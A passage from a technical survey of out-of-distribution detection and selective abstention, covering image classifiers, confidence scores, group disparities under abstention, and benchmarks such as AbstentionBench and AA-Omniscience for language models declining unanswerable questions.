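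Detection was even worse on text. BART, a language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accepted about 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions, the same share as for familiar pairs. The caption dataset uses the same three labels, so the model could still have answered many of them correctly. The test shows that the scores don't separate text from a new source from familiar text, which is less serious than missing a new class.

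### Disagreement that fades with more data

An ensemble of networks seems to offer a way around the confusion between ambiguous and novel inputs. Its total uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the averaged prediction, splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the members + disagreement among them.

The three networks gave the earlier airplane cat probabilities of 95%, 50% and 5%, so the total uncertainty is 0.69. Of this, 0.36 is the individual networks' own uncertainty and 0.33 is their disagreement. All three gave the blurred dog 50%, so the total is again 0.69 but the disagreement is zero. The disagreement reflects uncertainty about the networks' parameters, and many researchers have used it as a sign of novelty.

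Li and colleagues object that uncertainty about a network's parameters shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited data, only one setting of the parameters remains plausible, so there is no disagreement left to flag unfamiliar inputs. To test this, they took fixed features from an ImageNet network and trained a final layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, keeping a probability distribution over its weights. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

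The argument is strongest when the familiar data can determine the model's parameters. A large network has many parameter settings that give the same answers on familiar pictures but might give different answers for an airplane. The experiment doesn't test this because it varied only the final layer. It shows that adding familiar data can make this kind of detector worse, which few users would expect.

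### The price of training on outliers

Adding an "anything else" class lets a classifier label inputs that fit none of its other classes, but the classifier has to learn this class from examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognized bottles and cans as novel, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

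Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain about outliers, has a similar limit and another drawback. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without it. The method improved detection on most sets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%, in tests on pictures of the same classes from two other collections and on CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of distortion, such as blur, snow and fog. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures fell too.

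A likely reason is that training a network to be uncertain about a wide range of pictures also makes it uncertain about unusual pictures of things it knows. The lost accuracy can outweigh the benefit of detecting new classes. Suppose 20% of inputs come from a new camera and 1% belong to new classes. Losing 10 percentage points of accuracy on the new camera's pictures adds errors on 2% of all inputs, twice as many as the system could avoid by catching every input from a new class. But the experiment covered only one small type of network and one collection of outliers, and the networks had to answer every time. If many of the added errors came with low confidence, a system that can abstain could avoid some of them.

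### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

Most work on OOD detection assumes that novel inputs are harder to detect the more they resemble the training data. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found an exception. They trained networks to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant on pictures without pen marks, rulers or color charts. When they tested detection on pictures with ink on the skin, the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which is similar in color to the lesions, than for black ink.

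The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later experiments found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching.

Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks built from skin pictures, chest X-rays and photographs of industrial parts. On the real skin pictures, average AUROC was lower for artifacts that differed in color from the lesions, by 7.1 percentage points for feature-based scores and 1.5 points for confidence-based scores. Missing such pictures matters because the classifier was 9 points less accurate on pictures with black ink and 20 points less accurate on those with purple ink.

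The comparison of ink colors is weaker than its p-values suggest. Only 22 pictures had red ink alone, against 839 with black and 1,481 with purple. The researchers trained 25 networks and report a tiny p-value for the difference between red and green ink, but all 25 were tested on the same few pictures. The p-value therefore rules out luck in training the networks, but not some other peculiarity of those pictures. The color charts appear in far more pictures and gave a smaller difference, with an AUROC of 0.967 for colors similar to the lesions and 0.954 for other colors.

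To check whether color was the cause, Anthony and colleagues turned the red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the others the average color of a lesion, leaving the rest of each picture unchanged. The Mahalanobis distance again did better on the lesion-colored charts, with an AUROC of 0.961 compared with 0.938 for the black ones.

An experiment on chest X-rays provides even stronger evidence because it changed what the network had learned to look for. The network was trained to recognize an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright region, and the novel inputs were X-rays with a small square added. Detection was about 6% better for bright squares than for dark ones. The researchers then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, and detection became about 4% better for dark squares. How easily a square was detected therefore depended on how the heart looked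 in the training images.

Anthony and colleagues suggest that the cause is the way many scores weigh features. The Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions in which the features of familiar inputs vary a lot. In the skin network, the directions that responded most to an artifact's color also tended to have high variance (a correlation of 0.47), so even a big difference in color may have little effect on the score.

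Their repair removes the five directions that best distinguish artifacts of similar and dissimilar color before computing the score. They found these directions with the color charts and then tested the repair on ink, with these AUROCs:

| Score | Red ink | Other ink | Red ink, repaired | Other ink, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.775 | 0.758 |
| Length of the feature vector | 0.751 | 0.529 | 0.753 | 0.745 |
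| XOOD-M (extreme feature values) | 0.808 | 0.639 | 0.685 | 0.610 |

The repair nearly closes the gap for the first two scores but makes the third worse. It is also sensitive to the number of directions removed. Removing ten instead of five lowered the Mahalanobis distance to 0.537 for red ink and 0.594 for the other colors. Above all, finding the directions required novel artifacts in several colors. The repair transferred from charts to ink because the designers already knew that color was the problem. Varying the colors at random during training needs no such artifacts, but it helped some scores and harmed others, and strong variation lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

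### Training recipes that raise accuracy and hurt detection

Training changes that make a network more accurate can also make it a worse basis for detection. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, by Xiong, Xu and Yao, compared two versions of ResNet-50 from torchvision, a widely used software library. The newer version was trained with a more elaborate recipe, which raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 81%. The table gives AUROCs averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD sets, and its last column shows the results after a repair described below.

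| Score | Older recipe | Newer recipe | Newer recipe, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 0.830 | 0.728 | 0.831 |
| Activation shaping | 0.840 | 0.535 | 0.817 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.806 | 0.799 | 0.799 |

To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch, adding one change from the newer training recipe at a time. Longer training, erasing random parts of pictures and several other changes made little difference. Label smoothing and mixup, which both alter the training labels, caused the damage. Label smoothing replaces a label of 100% cat with, for example, 95% cat and 5% dog. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels, so a picture of a cat with a faint dog over it might be labeled 70% cat and 30% dog.

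With ordinary labels, the network can always reduce its training loss by widening the gap between the correct logit and the others. With a label of 95% cat, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.94, where softmax gives 95%, and a wider gap raises the loss. Xiong and colleagues proved that both techniques tend to hold down the largest logit during training. In their experiments, this logit fell by a larger percentage for familiar pictures than for novel ones. Equal percentage cuts would preserve the order of the two, but if a familiar picture's largest logit falls by 40%, from 10 to 6, and a novel picture's by 20%, from 8 to 6.4, the novel picture now looks more familiar.

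To repair an existing network, they keep its features and retrain only the final layer with ordinary labels. This needs no novel pictures, and a tenth of the training data was enough for a large improvement. Retraining restored the largest logit's earlier AUROC with almost no loss of accuracy, but its FPR95 was still 63%, compared with 53% under the older recipe. For networks trained from scratch, a revised form of mixup that keeps the logits of blended pictures below those of ordinary ones improved both accuracy and detection.

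The study by Krumpl and colleagues covers more training recipes but doesn't isolate the effects of their components. Above the standard recipe's accuracy, detection declined only slightly as accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.08), so high accuracy in itself does little harm. The pairing of recipe and detector mattered more, explaining 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. Several detectors, including activation shaping, did best or nearly best on the standard recipe, probably because their inventors developed them on it. GRAM lost less than 2 points on average when the recipe changed. A team that retrains its classifier to gain accuracy should therefore test its detector again, even if the classes and network design stay the same.

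### Larger models, repairs and partial usefulness

Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining helps. Their largest model was a ViT-G/14 transformer pretrained on internet-scale image data with DINOv2, a label-free method. With the softmax score, its FPR95 on *ImageNet-OOD* was 56%, compared with 83% for a small ResNet-18. But even the oracle's AUROC remained below 0.95 for this model, and the best practical detector did worse. Among 54 networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which includes the "novel" classes, were much better at detection on *ImageNet-OOD*, but their accuracy on familiar classes was nearly the same.

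Some failures have remedies that require no knowledge of the novel inputs, such as retraining the final layer. *Mahalanobis++*, by Müller and Hein, traces the uneven performance of the Mahalanobis distance across networks to large differences in the length of the feature vectors, and reports that scaling all vectors to the same length mitigates the problem. Such remedies help a score make better use of what the network has computed, but they can't make a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks compute a feature that separates dogs from cats.

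A detector can also be useful without recognizing most new classes. The position paper *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* favors using detectors as checks on a running system. In selective prediction, even confusing ambiguous inputs with novel ones can help, because a system should often abstain on both. In the experiments by Krumpl and colleagues, the softmax score separated correct from incorrect answers on familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.85. GRAM was much better at telling misclassified familiar pictures from novel ones, but it separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.50, no better than guessing. A system that relied on GRAM alone would catch more of the novel inputs that resemble the classifier's usual mistakes, but it would get no warning of the mistakes themselves.

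## Experiments with abstention when the data shift

Most of the experiments so far tested whether a score can separate novel inputs from familiar ones. For a system that can abstain, what matters more is whether it withholds its wrong answers. These are different tests, because a model can answer an OOD input correctly and a familiar one wrongly. Suppose a classifier trained on daytime pictures of cats and dogs receives 900 new daytime pictures and 100 taken at night:

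| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime pictures (familiar) | 855 | 45 |
| Night pictures (OOD) | 60 | 40 |

A perfect OOD detector would flag only the 100 night pictures, withholding 40 of the 85 wrong answers (47%) and 60 correct ones. If the 100 pictures showed new classes instead, every answer to them would be wrong. The detector would withhold 100 of 145 wrong answers and no correct ones, but it would still let through all 45 errors on familiar pictures.

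### Judging detectors by the errors they catch

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the two tests differ in practice. It paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) with nine OOD sets. Three sets showed new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three contained pictures altered by an attack to cause errors. With two networks, this gave 54 combinations.

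The first experiment simulated a perfect OOD detector by looking up where each picture came from. In most of the 18 tests with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It missed a larger share on the altered and attacked pictures, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The share of missed errors depends on how common novel inputs are. If a classifier is wrong on 6% of familiar pictures and half of all pictures are novel, a perfect novelty detector misses about 6% of the errors. If only 1% are novel, it misses 86%, because most errors then occur on familiar pictures. The test sets in such experiments contain far more novel pictures than most deployed systems would receive, so a missed share of 7% is probably optimistic.

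Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the rankings depended on the test. A method that draws boxes around the features of the training data and flags anything outside them caught the most errors, but this advantage didn't appear in the OOD results. They gave each detector that needed a threshold the one with the best F1 score, which a user can't find without labeled examples of what the detector should reject. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which studies how to choose thresholds, also judges detectors by the errors they catch.

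This standard doesn't require deciding what counts as OOD. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 pictures by factors of 2, 3 and 4, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. There is no objective point at which the pictures become OOD, but each of the network's answers is still either right or wrong.

### One score for every kind of failure

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared confidence scores from four research fields that had rarely tested their methods against each other. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. If a model's four answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, the selective risk is 0%, 0%, 33% and 25% as coverage rises, and the average is 15%. If the wrong answer had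 the lowest confidence, the average would be 6%.

A more accurate classifier also scores better on this measure. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict whether an answer is correct, had outperformed random dropout at separating right answers from wrong ones. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so in the new comparison it had a lower average risk on familiar pictures from both CIFAR datasets.

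The table gives the average selective risk of pretrained transformers with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. The second row covers pictures of unseen members of known groups, such as a tiger when the network learned "large carnivore" from other animals.

| Test pictures | Softmax | Largest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen members of known groups | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
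| Distorted | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, since no classifier can be right about a new class. The Mahalanobis distance helps with the new classes from CIFAR-10 but more than doubles the risk on unseen members of known groups, probably because a tiger's features look unusual even when the network correctly labels it a large carnivore. Across all their datasets, which included camera-trap photographs and tissue slides, Jaeger and colleagues found no method that beat the softmax baseline over a realistic range of failures. The OOD methods outperformed the others mainly on new classes that differed greatly from the training data.

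They also found that rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can make the softmax score perform worse. In 32-bit numbers, a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 rounds to exactly 1, which leaves many confident answers tied. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for separating a transformer's right and wrong answers on CIFAR-10 from 0.86 to 0.95. Some published improvements over softmax may therefore partly reflect rounding errors.

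### How abstention gets worse under shift

Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee for arbitrary new inputs relies on abstention, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies the same idea to systems that learn by imitation. How well this works in practice depends largely on whether the system abstains on the right inputs.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that ranks all its correct answers above all its wrong ones. If a classifier is 80% accurate overall, the ideal system could answer 80% of inputs without an error. A real one that is 92% accurate on the 80% it answers has a gap of 8 percentage points. They trace the gap to five sources: unpredictable labels, a model too simple for the task, poor ranking of the answers, small samples, and a remainder that includes data shift. Ordinary calibration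 does little to close the gap because lowering every confidence value by the same rule may make the values more accurate but rarely changes their order.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that the gap widened as the shift became more severe, in experiments with artificial data, CIFAR-10 images with five levels of distortion, and cancer slides from a different hospital system. The ranking itself may not have got worse, because the gap also grows when there are more errors to rank. A system that answers a random half of its inputs has a gap of 5 points if the classifier is 95% accurate and 40 points if it is 60% accurate. Whether or not the ranking got worse, a threshold chosen on familiar data lets through more errors than its designers expected.

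A model can also stay confident when its input loses information. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a video model's confidence changed only modestly when the model received a third as many frames.

### Questions from unfamiliar sources

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested abstention on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. They trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers appear in a given Wikipedia passage. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, based on sources such as news articles and web snippets. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly but only 18% to 48% of those from the other collections. Rejecting every unfamiliar question would therefore have discarded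 many correct answers.

Thresholding the softmax score accepts too many answers to unfamiliar questions. When its softmax confidence was 60%, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on other data. A user who wants 80% accuracy would accept the SQuAD answers and reject the others, but no threshold can separate them because they have the same score.

Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a second, simpler model to predict whether BERT's answer was right, using BERT's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained it on data from SQuAD and one of the five other collections, but never the one used in the test. The table gives the average coverage over all 20 pairings of training and test collections.

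| Basis for abstaining | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 48% | 21% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD | 54% | 27% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and another collection | 56% | 29% |
| Ideal ranking of the same answers | 75% | 67% |

Training the predictor on data from a known new source thus gave some protection against unforeseen sources, but improved results by only about 2 points over training it on SQuAD alone. The gain was largest when the two collections were similar, for example when both used web snippets. No collection helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The system may also have made fewer mistakes than were counted. In a sample of 100 confident answers marked wrong for one pair of collections, 62 were valid alternatives or differed only slightly in wording from the expected answer.

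### Groups that abstention leaves behind

Abstaining can raise a system's overall accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies five datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the correct label. In one, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network may learn to classify birds by the background. Each group is a combination of label and feature, such as waterbirds on land.

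On celebrity photographs labeled by hair color, accuracy fell further for the group where it was already lowest as the system abstained more. Results were mixed for birds, chest X-rays and online comments. On pairs of sentences, accuracy for the worst group rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell from 100% to 50%, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

The distribution of margins within each group explains this. With two classes, an answer's confidence is 0 if its probability is 50% and 1 if its probability is 88%. The margin equals the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. With a threshold of 1, the system gives right answers with margins of at least 1 and wrong answers with margins of −1 or lower, and withholds the rest. The table shows what happens if the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

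| Group | Accuracy without abstaining | Accuracy with threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, average margin 1.5 | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| Minority, average margin 0.5 | 69% | 82% | 38% |
| Minority, average margin −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the last row, most of the bell curve lies below zero, so raising the threshold removes right answers faster than wrong ones and leaves answers that are more likely to be confident mistakes. If this minority makes up 10% of inputs, overall accuracy still rises from 88% to 96%, and a team that looks only at overall accuracy would think abstention was working well. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, accuracy rises with the threshold if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below.

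Even the minority in the middle row benefits less from abstention than it could. Suppose it too makes up 10% of inputs, and the system withholds the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. The minority's accuracy would then be 92% instead of 82%. On the real datasets, the worst groups' accuracy was also well below what they would get if answers were withheld this way.

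Many patients with fluid around the lungs already have a chest tube, and a network can learn to recognize the tube. It then tends to fail on patients without one, who may matter most because they may be undiagnosed. Jones and colleagues got much more even results across groups by training networks to minimize error on the worst-performing group, and abstention then improved accuracy for that group too. Like calibrating separately for each group, this works only for groups identified in advance.

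Unequal coverage is a problem in itself, since in the example the minorities get an answer about half as often as the majority. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that deferring uncertain cases to people can amplify disparities where uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. The choice of score can affect the gap in coverage between groups. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tested three pretrained image-text models on the bird pictures, and for all three, the margin score produced a larger gap than the largest logit did. On a second dataset, neither score was better at every level of coverage.

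### Rejecting errors and novel inputs together

A system can aim to withhold both kinds of wrong answer. If n is the probability that an input is novel and p is the probability of the top class if it is not, the chance of a wrong answer is

n + (1 − n) × (1 − p).

If n is the probability that an input is novel and p is the probability that the answer is right when the input is not novel, the chance of a wrong answer is 1 − (1 − n)p. With n = 2% and p = 97%, this chance is about 5%, so Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.1 would accept the answer. For an airplane with n = 60% and p = 95%, the chance is 62%, and the rule would abstain. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also lets the user decide how much each kind of mistake matters. n is hard to estimate because it depends on how common novel inputs are and what they look like.

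Some practical methods merge several signals into one score instead of estimating n. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) takes this approach, and *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) proposes a single score meant to be low for novel inputs, attacks and ordinary errors.

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) use separate scores for novelty and confidence, each with its own threshold, and accept an answer only if it passes both. The novelty test could reject an airplane labeled "cat" with 95% confidence, and the confidence test could reject a blurred dog. On the OpenOOD benchmark, using two scores clearly helped with far-OOD images but only marginally with near-OOD ones.

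The comparison's design favors using two scores over one. The main measure takes the best result over all pairs of thresholds, including pairs in which one threshold accepts everything, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. A user who has to set both thresholds without seeing the novel inputs could do worse with two scores than with one.

The joint measure is still useful for choosing between classifiers. Li, Sha and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way and another with CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into one another. CutMix slightly improved accuracy and made handwritten digits easier to detect as novel, but made the network worse at distinguishing its errors from its correct predictions. Overall, the ordinary network was more reliable.

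### People who search for confident errors

A white dog that looks familiar and gets the label "cat" with high confidence would pass both thresholds. Ordinary operation may never reveal such an error because, as Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* explains, people typically check a model's low-confidence answers and not its high-confidence ones.

Attenberg and colleagues worked with classifiers that keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Hate speech appears on fewer than one page in 1,000. If a classifier recognizes 95% of such pages, someone would have to check about 20,000 random pages to find one it missed. The researchers instead paid crowd workers up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the classifier, with larger rewards for more confident mistakes.

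The first designs worked badly because workers had to wait for a verdict, and many submitted harmless pages wrongly flagged as hate speech, which were easier to find. The final version showed the classifier's answer immediately and asked for each kind of mistake separately. For hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 27% of the submitted pages, compared with 9% of pages in a sample spread evenly over its confidence levels. For adult content, it was wrong on more than 25% of the submitted pages and 16% of the sample. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had labeled the page harmless with 100% confidence.

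These percentages measure how efficient the search was, not how often the classifier fails, because the workers were looking for failures. The errors they found also followed patterns. A new model trained on some of these errors classified others well but did poorly on errors from the ordinary sample. The workers had found whole types of page that the classifier misclassified, while the usual checks had mostly turned up borderline cases.

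Lakkaraju and colleagues ask people only to label examples that an algorithm selects. The algorithm groups a model's confident predictions by features and confidence, then samples more often from groups where it has already found errors while still exploring the others. The main experiment recreated their example of a model trained on data in which every dog was black. The algorithm concentrated on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and sampled less from white cats, which the model classified correctly.

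When it could check 20% of the confident "cat" predictions, the search was more productive than checking random pictures, the least confident ones or those farthest from the training data. The last comparison matters because distance from the training data is a common detection score. But the researchers had created the errors by removing dogs of certain colors, so the errors clustered neatly, and they counted any confidence above 65% as high. They acknowledge that the method can do no better than a blind search if the available features don't distinguish the errors.

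*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two strategies. It summarizes the model's confident predictions as readable rules, which crowd workers then try to contradict. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a rule might be "if the animal is white, it is a cat", and a worker could refute it with a picture of a white dog. Workers can supply examples missing from the collected data, whereas the algorithm by Lakkaraju and colleagues can only select from pictures already collected.

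## Tests of abstention in language models

The designers of a cat-and-dog classifier can list its labels and inspect its training data, but neither is practical for a large language model. Developers train the model on much of the web, so nobody can easily tell which subjects are missing from the training text, and the model can phrase an answer in countless ways. Unfamiliarity is also a poor guide to which questions the model should decline. A school arithmetic problem with one number deleted has no answer, even though it looks almost exactly like thousands of problems in the training text.

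Researchers therefore test directly whether a model declines questions that it can't or shouldn't answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, sort such questions into six kinds:

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | How many planets have life? |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? (He won one.) |
| Stale | Who holds the marathon record? (It may have changed since training.) |
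| Subjective | Which opera is the best? |
| Underspecified context | How much medicine does a dog need at 5 mg per kilogram? (Its weight is missing.) |
| Underspecified intent | Who won the final? (The sport and year are missing.) |

Few of these questions are out-of-distribution in the sense used for images. The danger is a confident mistake, such as giving a definite dose for a dog whose weight is unknown. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as abstention if it avoids a direct answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or pointing out a false premise.

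### Signals of doubt in free text

A system that decides whether to show or withhold a model's answer needs a confidence score, as a classifier does. The score that takes the least computation comes from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the words or parts of words that the model generates one at a time. If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, the average of their negative logarithms is 0.34, and a higher average suggests lower confidence. But a token can also have a low probability because there are several good ways to phrase the same fact.

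Another option is to ask the model how confident it is, or whether its proposed answer is true. The evidence on stated confidence is mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which stated confidence performed poorly or didn't carry over to new settings, and one in which it became better calibrated as models got larger, given the right prompt.

A system can also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, does this by meaning instead of wording:

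1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" do when the question asks for Australia's capital.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ (share × ln share), where each share is a group's fraction of the answers.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to the question about Australia's capital, in five wordings that occur 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 times. The entropy of the wordings is 1.56 in every row below, but the semantic entropy depends on what the answers mean.

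| Ten sampled answers | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All mean Canberra | 1.56 | 0 |
| Seven mean Canberra, three mean Sydney | 1.56 | 0.61 |
| All mean Sydney | 1.56 | 0 |

In the second row, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, so the semantic entropy is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.61. The method correctly ignores differences in phrasing, but it gives the same score to a model that always answers "Canberra" and one that always answers "Sydney".

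A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. One kind is trained on questions with known answers to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Once trained, it adds almost no computation. Semantic entropy doesn't require known answers, but the model must answer every question several times. Another kind of probe predicts the semantic entropy, which avoids the repeated sampling but misses the same errors as semantic entropy.

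### Errors that a model repeats

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this blind spot matters, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three question sets, one on general knowledge and two on biomedicine. The table shows the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones on the general-knowledge questions.

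| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Neither semantic entropy nor the probe was better for every model. For Qwen3, semantic entropy was near zero on a substantial share of the questions, some answered correctly and others incorrectly. The probe gave these same questions a range of scores and often rated the wrong answers as riskier.

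A score with an AUROC of 0.84 can still fail a user who needs a low error rate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions have a semantic entropy of exactly zero and the model gets 80 of those 400 wrong. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all 400, with a selective risk of 20%, so a user who wants at most 10% errors would have to reject everything. In the experiments, no entropy-based score brought Ministral's error rate on one of the biomedical collections down to 15% while letting the model answer a meaningful share of the questions. Thresholds tuned for stricter targets let through far more errors than intended.

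Combining entropy with the probe lowered this floor and improved most other results. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions, where adding the probe didn't reliably bring error rates closer to their targets. Phillips and colleagues tested small models on short answers, so they leave open whether larger models fail in the same way.

The probe can't fully solve the problem of consistent errors either. If a model has learned a widespread false belief from its training text, the tokens of the false answer will have high probabilities, repeated samples will agree, and the model will probably state high confidence. A probe can catch the error only if the activations differ from those behind a true answer and the probe has learned to recognize that difference from its labeled examples.

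### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. Its main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that abstentions were usually appropriate, so most failures were definite answers to unanswerable questions.

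Across 20 models, abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical set called MediQ. Scaling Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average. More accurate models abstained more on arithmetic problems with missing information, but less on questions whose answers had changed since training.

The researchers created some of the unanswerable questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems and keeping only the final question. They then compared two open reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were made from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Each pair shares a design and pretraining data, so the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning training. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science,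 the subjects the training had targeted. The models often invented the missing information and then solved the resulting problem.

Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed level or got worse. Its reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. In such cases, the model has the information that a probe would need but fails to use it properly in its answer.

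Instructions on when to abstain improved results for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that they fix the underlying weakness.

The evidence on reasoning comes mainly from just two pairs of models, which are now old, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human annotators only 88% of the time. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but a drop of 24% is harder to attribute to errors by the judge.

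Another experiment points to a possible cause. The researchers tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the early stages, except on questions with missing context, and then declined after a stage that rewarded the model for answers a program could verify as correct.

### The incentive to guess

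Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models keep guessing because benchmarks reward it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, adopt this argument as the basis for a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. Under ordinary grading, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

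p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

which is above zero for any p above zero. Abstaining can never raise the score. If a wrong answer instead costs k points, the expected score is

p − k(1 − p),

and guessing pays only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). A penalty of 1 makes the break-even point 50%, and a penalty of 9 makes it 90%. This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 1/(1 + k). Ordinary grading corresponds to k = 0, where a rejection costs as much as an error.

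Suppose a model is sure of 60 answers out of 100 and has a 20% chance of being right on each of the other 40. Under ordinary grading, guessing on those 40 raises its expected accuracy from 60% to 68%. If each wrong answer loses a point, guessing lowers its expected score from 60 to 36 (68 − 32).

Jackson and colleagues use this penalty in their index:

index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

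The index counts partly correct answers and abstentions as zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a loophole. In their first results, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36. The most cautious model they tested still attempted 42% of the questions.

A penalty also doesn't measure how well a model chooses which questions to decline. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% of all questions, compared with 8%), but the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. Declining questions at random would also reduce the number of wrong answers.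 Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models at the same coverage.

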